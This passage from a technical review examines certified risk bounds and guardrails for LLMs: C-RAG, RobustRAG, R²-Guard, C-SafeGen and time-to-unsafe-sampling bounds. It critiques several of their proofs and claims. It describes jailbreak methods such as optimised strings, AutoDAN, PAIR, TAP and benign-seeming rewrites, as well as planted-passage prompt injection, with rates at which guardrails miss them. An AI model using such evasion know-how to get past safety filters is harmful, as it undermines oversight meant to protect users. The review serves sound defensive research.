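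*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) shows how much a mismatch between calibration and test data can matter. The researchers calibrated a checker to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using easy examples in which the cited passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. On harder, human-labelled examples, the same threshold caught only 37%. Recalibrating on realistic examples restores the guarantee, but more citations then need review.

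Kang and colleagues recognise that suitable calibration data may be hard to collect because users' queries change over time. They suggest discarding out-of-scope calibration examples, or reweighting the rest to resemble expected traffic. The certificate also applies only to the system as calibrated. Replacing the model or adding documents to the store may change the losses even if the queries stay the same, so the operator needs to calibrate again.

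### The proof that retrieval helps

Kang and colleagues also set out to prove that retrieval makes a system safer. Their theorem says that the bound with retrieval, $\hat\alpha_{\text{rag}}$, is lower than the bound without it, $\hat\alpha$, with high probability:

$$\Pr[\hat\alpha_{\text{rag}} < \hat\alpha] \ge 1 - p_t - p_r$$

Here $p_t$ depends on the quality of the transformer (the type of neural network behind LLMs) and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The term $p_r$ depends on the retriever. With a very large knowledge base, it falls to $25/(16N_{\text{rag}})$, where $N_{\text{rag}}$ is the number of retrieved examples. That is 0.31 for five examples, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement with a probability of at most 69%. For a single example, $p_r$ is above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

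The assumptions differ greatly from the conditions in a real chatbot. The transformer has one layer, whereas Llama-2-7B has 32, and the proof treats each retrieved example as a single token. The retriever must be better than random, and fairly consistent, at distinguishing examples that have the same meaning as the query from those that don't. The knowledge base must be large enough to contain many examples of even the rarest answer. The transformer must also beat a benchmark that the paper calls random. In effect, even without retrieval, it must on average give the right answer a higher probability than the most likely wrong one.

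One further condition looks impossible to meet. A transformer distributes its attention over the examples in the prompt, and the shares add up to 1. The theorem assumes that every example matching the query receives at least a share $d^+$, and that $N_{\text{rag}} > 2/d^+$. With ten retrieved examples, $d^+$ would have to be above 0.2. The proof also requires more than half of the retrieved examples to match on average, so some cases must have at least six matches. Those six would receive more than 1.2 in total, which exceeds the available 1. Unless Kang and colleagues meant a different definition of attention, the conditions contradict each other and the theorem doesn't apply to any transformer.

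A second theorem extends the claim to shifted queries under the same condition, with a penalty for poorer retrieval. None of this affects the risk bounds, which don't depend on how the model works, but it means that the claim that retrieval lowers risk depends on the experiments.

### Experiments

Kang and colleagues tested C-RAG on four text-generation datasets. The tasks were to write subject lines for Enron emails (AESLC), sentences that use given concepts (CommonGen), descriptions of structured data (DART) and descriptions of restaurants (E2E). The knowledge base held over six million documents from 30 public datasets.

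C-RAG compares four retrievers. BM25 matches words, while the other three compare embeddings: one from the Beijing research institute BAAI, one from OpenAI, and one trained on data from the same domain as the tests. Retrieval lowered the risk bound with all four, and the one trained on in-domain data generally did best.

The loss was 1 − ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference text. The table shows the bounds at 90% confidence on AESLC with OpenAI's retriever.

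| Examples retrieved | Llama-2-7b | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.829 | 0.823 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.868 | 0.795 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.793 | 0.772 |

Retrieval helped all three models, although a single example didn't help Llama-2-7b. The gains for the other two had levelled off by the fourth example. With three examples, Llama-2-7b had a smaller upper bound on risk than the larger Llama-2-13b had with none.

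The bounds are still high. A bound of 0.836 certifies only that the average ROUGE-L score is at least 0.164. This is partly because ROUGE-L penalizes good subject lines that are worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "Lunch on Friday", "Meal at the end of the week" has a loss of 1, while "No lunch on Friday" has a loss of about 0.14. The experiments therefore measure text quality rather crudely, and they don't measure harm or even whether an answer is true.

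To check the bounds, Kang and colleagues drew random test sets and calculated the average loss on each. The averages stayed below the bound, sometimes by as little as 0.001. This confirms that the method bounds the average loss when the test data resemble the calibration data, as proved. The experiment did not test single answers or attacks.

The method accepts any bounded loss, and Kang and colleagues suggest using it for bias and ethical risks. *C-SafeGen* later applied a certificate to safety. To do this, a developer needs harm scores for the calibration answers. If a classifier produces the scores, the certificate limits the classifier's average score and does not cover harm that the classifier misses. Chen and colleagues used human ratings for this reason.

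### Certificates for planted passages and unsupported claims

C-RAG also gives no protection against someone who tampers with the document store. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has a certificate for this case. This certificate is much closer than C-RAG's to the worst-case certificates for image classifiers. For certain questions, it proves that the answer will be correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of planted passages, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

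An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single malicious passage can control the answer. RobustRAG has the LLM answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, one of them planted. Six of the other nine lead to the right answer, and three lead to the same wrong one. The planted passage can add only one vote to the wrong answer, so the right one still wins by six votes to four. For free text, RobustRAG counts keywords or averages the model's next-token predictions.

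Xiang and colleagues tested this with one planted passage out of ten, on 100 questions per dataset. They could certify correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and to 24% to 49% when the same dataset required short written answers. In an actual attack on the written questions, a planted instruction made Llama-2-7B give the attacker's answer 97% of the time without a defense and 7% of the time with keyword counting.

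RobustRAG usually loses some accuracy when there is no attack, and it certifies nothing once half the passages are malicious. Certifying that an answer is correct also requires knowing the correct answer, which is possible for test questions but not for live ones. Much as with C-RAG, an operator can apply the 71% to future users only by assuming that their questions resemble the test set.

*CiteGuard*, a paper from ICML 2026, addresses answers whose cited sources don't support them. It scores how well the retrieved evidence supports each sentence, converts the score into a p-value, and removes sentences that fail the test. The developer sets a limit on the expected share of unsupported claims among those that remain. With a limit of 10%, the measured share fell from 28–31% to below 10% on two standard datasets, and the system kept 86–92% of the supported claims. The limit still applies to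 an average and assumes that the calibration data resemble future queries, but the share of unsupported claims is far closer to what a user cares about than overlap with a reference text.

Filtering can remove too many claims, though. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied a similar filter to questions that require combining several documents. Stricter targets raised the share of responses in which the evidence supported every claim, but also removed more claims and, in some settings, left many responses empty.

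## R²-Guard and C-SafeGen: safety rules and certificates in later guardrails

After RigorLLM and C-RAG, Li and her doctoral student Mintong Kang built R²-Guard, a filter that combines classifier scores with written rules. The evidence for it comes entirely from experiments. They then tried to certify a guardrail in C-SafeGen. The certificate bounds the risk score that the guardrail itself assigns to a model's output, so harmful text that the guardrail misses adds little to the score.

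### How R²-Guard combines scores with rules

Most filters score each category of harm separately, even where the categories overlap. Kang and Li (2025) argued in *R²-Guard* that this discards information. In their example, a prompt describes a drunken sexual encounter and a wish to hurt oneself afterwards. The classifiers gave it 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for intent to self-harm, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for being unsafe overall. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through, but R²-Guard raised the overall score to 0.63.

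It does this with 52 rules. Thirty-five are direct, meaning that one category implies "unsafe". The other 17 are indirect and relate categories to each other, for example "intent to self-harm implies self-harm". R²-Guard considers every possible combination $\mu$ of true and false labels, which Kang and Li call a possible world, and gives each one a weight:

$$F(\mu \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i\mu_i + (1-p_i)(1-\mu_i)\big]\ \exp\Big(\sum_{j} w_j\,\mathbb{I}[\mu \sim R_j]\Big)$$

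The first part is the probability of that combination, calculated from the classifiers' scores $p_i$, which are treated as independent. The second part multiplies it by $e^{w_j}$ for every rule $R_j$ that the combination obeys. The final score is the total weight of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total weight of all combinations.

A simplified case uses two labels from the example and one rule, "intent to self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 5.57, the average that Kang and Li's method learned. Only the relative weights of the label combinations matter, so one can divide the weight of the combination that breaks the rule by $e^{5.57} \approx 262$ and leave the others unchanged.

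| Intent to self-harm | Unsafe | Classifiers' probability | After applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| No | Yes | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Yes | No | 0.218 | 0.001 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.202 | 0.202 |

The two unsafe rows add up to 0.480 out of a new total of 0.783, so the score rises from 0.48 to 0.61.

A direct rule can only raise the overall score, and weak category scores accumulate. If ten categories each score 0.1 and the overall score is 0.3, ten such rules raise it to 0.55. This would be reasonable if the ten scores were separate pieces of evidence, but some of R²-Guard's categories overlap. They come from several classifiers, three of which have their own category for violence, and no rule accounts for this.

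The number of combinations doubles with each label. Thirty-five categories plus "unsafe" give $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion. Kang and Li therefore built a second version, a probabilistic circuit that groups related categories and works through one group at a time. Seven groups of five would need only 448 combinations. The circuit was as accurate as the full calculation and took 0.006 seconds per prompt instead of 0.11.

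### Accuracy, jailbreaks and speed

R²-Guard had an average AUPRC of 0.882 on six datasets, compared with 0.833 for taking the highest score from the same classifiers without rules. Much of the gain comes from TwinSafety, a dataset that Kang and Li built themselves from pairs of similar safe and unsafe prompts, such as asking for cocaine's chemical formula and asking where to find cocaine. R²-Guard gained 14 points on TwinSafety and an average of about 3 points on the other five datasets.

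For the jailbreak test, Kang and Li used harmful requests from AdvBench, the same source as in RigorLLM's tests. Five attacks add an optimised string to the request. AutoDAN evolves whole prompts from a pool of existing jailbreaks, while PAIR and TAP use another LLM to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table shows the share of requests each filter caught.

| Guardrail | No attack | Five strings | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
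|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 82% | 36–71% | 74% | 49% | 10% |
| Highest score, no rules | 88% | 66–81% | 80% | 56% | 28% |
| Aegis-Permissive | 90% | 81–86% | 82% | 83% | 30% |
| R²-Guard (circuit) | 100% | 97–100% | 95% | 58% | 37% |

R²-Guard did very well against attacks that add strings to a prompt, but much worse against attacks that rewrite the prompt. Kang and Li attribute the worse results to rewrites that make the request less harmful, such as changing "grab the gun" to "grab the water gun". That probably explains some of the misses, but they don't say how many.

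The R²-Guard paper also states that its filter remained well ahead of the others under PAIR and TAP. The paper's figures contradict this for PAIR, where Aegis-Permissive caught 83% and LTN, another logic-based method, caught 85%. Those two figures may be copying errors, since they match the same filters' averages in the paper's main jailbreak table to three decimal places (0.833 and 0.848).

One of the five strings targeted a small model that Kang and Li had trained to imitate R²-Guard. R²-Guard itself still caught 97% of the requests. RigorLLM's tests included no comparable attack. Attacking R²-Guard directly would be a harder test, and several of its classifiers are public.

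As with RigorLLM, the attack test contained only harmful prompts, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate. This matters more here because the rules raise scores while the threshold stays at 0.5, and some of the improvement under attack could come from that shift alone. The AUPRC results don't have this problem because AUPRC covers all thresholds.

Kang and Li cite RigorLLM but did not test it. R²-Guard and RigorLLM both caught nearly every attack that added a string to the prompt, so those results don't show which filter is better. Testing both against the PAIR and TAP attacks might show a difference, but the RigorLLM paper did not use either attack.

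The rules add almost no running time. R²-Guard took 1.35 seconds per prompt, of which LlamaGuard accounted for 1.34. A version with lighter classifiers took about 0.40 seconds and still beat LlamaGuard on all three datasets in that comparison.

### Missing rules

Direct rules alone raised average AUPRC only from 0.833 to 0.841. Adding the indirect rules brought it to 0.882, so an operator who lists the categories but leaves out how they relate would lose most of the benefit.

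With indirect rules alone, the figure fell to 0.436. Kang and Li explain that these rules never mention "unsafe". By their formula, the initial "unsafe" score should stay unchanged whether every direct rule is removed or all the weights are set to zero. Yet on the OpenAI dataset they report 0.275 with the direct rules removed and 0.854 with the weights set to zero. Either the software differs from the printed formula or the two tests differed in some other way.

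An operator can add a category by supplying a classifier and some rules, without retraining the rest of the guardrail. This worked when Kang and Li added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one after another. They consider the case of a harm with neither a classifier nor a rule largely unrealistic, because regulations and company policies already list the categories. For such cases, they suggest sending a human any prompt that doesn't resemble a known category, but they leave this for future work. The suggestion deserves a test because attackers don't have to stay within a published list.

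The group's earlier paper *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) combined image classifiers with rules such as "a stop sign is an octagon". It certified how often a set of predicted labels would include the right one, even if an attacker altered the image within a fixed distance. R²-Guard uses very similar rules but has no certificate, presumably because a jailbreak has no comparable distance limit.

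*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) then applied rule circuits to AI agents. An LLM turns policy documents into formal rules, including rules about the order of events, which R²-Guard can't express. Before the agent acts, ShieldAgent uses tools and generated code to check which conditions hold. It identified 90.1% of violated rules with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Its verdicts still depend on the LLM translating the policy correctly. Because the rules have learned weights, it may also allow an action that breaks a minor rule.

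### Checking text while the model writes it

A normal output filter waits for the full answer and then blocks or releases it. *C-SafeGen* (by the same three researchers) instead checks the answer claim by claim, where a claim is roughly a sentence:

1. The LLM writes as usual until a full stop or line break becomes likely enough and the current claim has reached a minimum length.
2. The guardrail scores the prompt and everything written so far. It compares the score for "safe" with the highest score for any harmful category.
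3. If "safe" leads by more than a margin $\alpha_b$, the claim stays. With scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the claim would pass at a margin of 0.4 and fail at 0.6.
4. If the claim fails, the system deletes it, returns to the end of the previous claim and lets the LLM try again. It keeps its stored calculations for the earlier claims, which saves time.
5. If the LLM gets stuck, the system disturbs its internal state, for example by adding random noise, so that it writes something different.

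The paper describes $\alpha_b = 1$ as the strictest setting, but under its formula this setting would reject every claim, because no lead can exceed 1.

Kang, Chen and Li also state a theorem that, without step 5, the method produces answers with exactly the same probabilities as generating complete answers and discarding every unsafe one. They assume that at least one safe answer exists and that an unsafe beginning makes the whole answer unsafe.

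This is false in general. Suppose an answer has two claims, and the LLM opens with A or B equally often. Both openings are safe. The second claim is safe 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. If one discards complete unsafe answers, 90% of the remaining answers begin with A. C-SafeGen never reconsiders a safe opening, so it keeps B half the time and retries the second claim until one passes. The proof goes wrong when it adds up the repeated attempts. If an attempt fails with probability $u$ and produces a given safe claim with probability $v$, the chance of ending with that claim is

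$$v + uv + u^2v + \cdots = \frac{v}{1-u}$$

The proof has an extra factor of $1-u$ in each term and arrives at $v$.

The risk certificate works for any way of generating text, so the error doesn't affect it. But the error shows a practical weakness. Jailbreaks often make a model begin with a harmless phrase of agreement, and C-SafeGen would keep that opening and retry only what follows.

### What the certificate covers

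The certificate uses the same calculation as C-RAG with a different loss. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the risk is

$$R_G(x,y) = 1 - G(\text{"safe"} \mid x, y)$$

where $G$ is the guardrail's probability that the answer is safe. With confidence $1-\delta$, the resulting bound holds for the average risk on prompts from the calibration source, although the paper again prints it as if it covered a single answer. A second theorem, also carried over from C-RAG, selects configurations that stay below a chosen limit.

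The guardrail therefore both selects which claims stay and scores the result. Any harmful text that remains is text the guardrail rated as fairly safe.

Retrying can make this worse. Suppose a jailbroken model writes a harmful answer 80% of the time, and the guardrail catches 90% of harmful answers and passes every harmless one. For simplicity, suppose also that each answer is one claim and that attempts are independent. On any attempt, 20% of answers are harmless and pass, 8% are harmful and pass, and the guardrail rejects the other 72%. If the system blocked rejected answers, 8% of users would receive a harmful answer. If it retried until an answer passed, 29% would (0.08/0.28). That is still far better than 80%, but the certified risk could be close to zero, because the guardrail gives low scores to the harmful answers it misses.

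According to an appendix, the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality. Human ratings of the calibration answers would remove that dependence but would cost more.

Like C-RAG's guarantee, C-SafeGen's no longer applies if an attacker uses new kinds of prompts, even if the calibration set includes older jailbreaks. *C-SafeGen* acknowledges this in its appendix and leaves online certification, which would adapt as queries arrive, to future work. The abstract on the paper's conference page announces a proof for online certification, but the full text posted in October 2026 has no such theorem.

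Kang, Chen and Li tested C-SafeGen on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, a similar collection of harmful requests, and added strings optimised against the LLM. They report using Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-13B, although Meta did not release a 13B version of Llama 3.1. LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma served as guardrails. C-SafeGen had a lower average risk, both certified and measured, than the other methods they tried, which included safety reminders in the prompt and picking the safest of ten answers. Every configuration they evaluated with a risk limit of 0.10 stayed below that limit. C-SafeGen took about 7 seconds per prompt, or under 5 when it reused stored calculations, while picking from ten answers took over 40.

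These results confirm the bound on the guardrail's score. The attacks targeted the LLM, not the guardrail, which is the easier case for C-SafeGen. The paper reports no human ratings or measure of how useful the answers were, though its introduction claims that the method preserves quality.

Li's group does not seem to have published a newer guardrail with a certificate. The 2026 papers on Kang's publication list concern automated attack testing and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Outside the group, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to write instructions that turn a general-purpose LLM into a guardrail. The method certifies a limit on the share of attacks that the guardrail misses, while trying to let through as many harmless prompts as possible. The share of missed attacks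 is a better thing to certify than the guardrail's rating of its own output, though the bound still depends on the calibration attacks resembling later ones.

### When unsafe outputs are rare

Human ratings become impractical when harm is very rare. To certify a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million rated answers, none of them harmful. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead asked how many times one can run a given prompt before the first unsafe answer appears.

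If every answer to a prompt has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer takes 1,000 attempts on average, but it may come much earlier. There is at least a 90% chance that it comes at attempt 106 or later, and 106 is the largest number for which this is true. The method predicts this kind of lower bound for each new prompt without generating any answers to it.

Many prompts produce nothing unsafe within any practical number of attempts. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Davidov and colleagues used the statistics developed for such cases and also chose how long to test each prompt, which a medical trial can't do with its patients.

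They first train a model to predict the bound. For each calibration prompt, they then choose at random, with a known probability, whether to generate enough answers to check the prediction or none at all. A selected prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, to represent the similar prompts they skipped. Finally, they adjust the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that fail too early is at most 10%.

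With confidence $1-\delta$, the share of new prompts for which the bound holds is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target failure rate, $n$ is the number of calibration prompts and $\gamma$ is the largest weight that any prompt can have. With about 20,000 prompts, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees 87% if $\gamma = 1$ and only 72% if $\gamma = 10$. Saving on generated answers therefore weakens the guarantee.

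In the main experiment, Davidov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, to generate about 30 million completions for 99,442 sentence beginnings from a toxicity dataset. Their method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget they tried. A simpler way of allocating the budget often missed the target when the budget was small.

Like C-SafeGen, the experiment relied on a classifier to decide what was unsafe. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it may fail for prompts selected for their unusually high bounds, which are the ones an operator would most like to trust. The guarantee allows successive answers to depend on each other, as they do when an attacker keeps revising a jailbreak, but new prompts and the way people follow them up must come from the same source as in calibration. The method also only partly solves the problem of rarity, because it caps its bounds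 to limit computation. The cap in this experiment was below 2,400 attempts, so the method could not have certified that a prompt was safe for a million.
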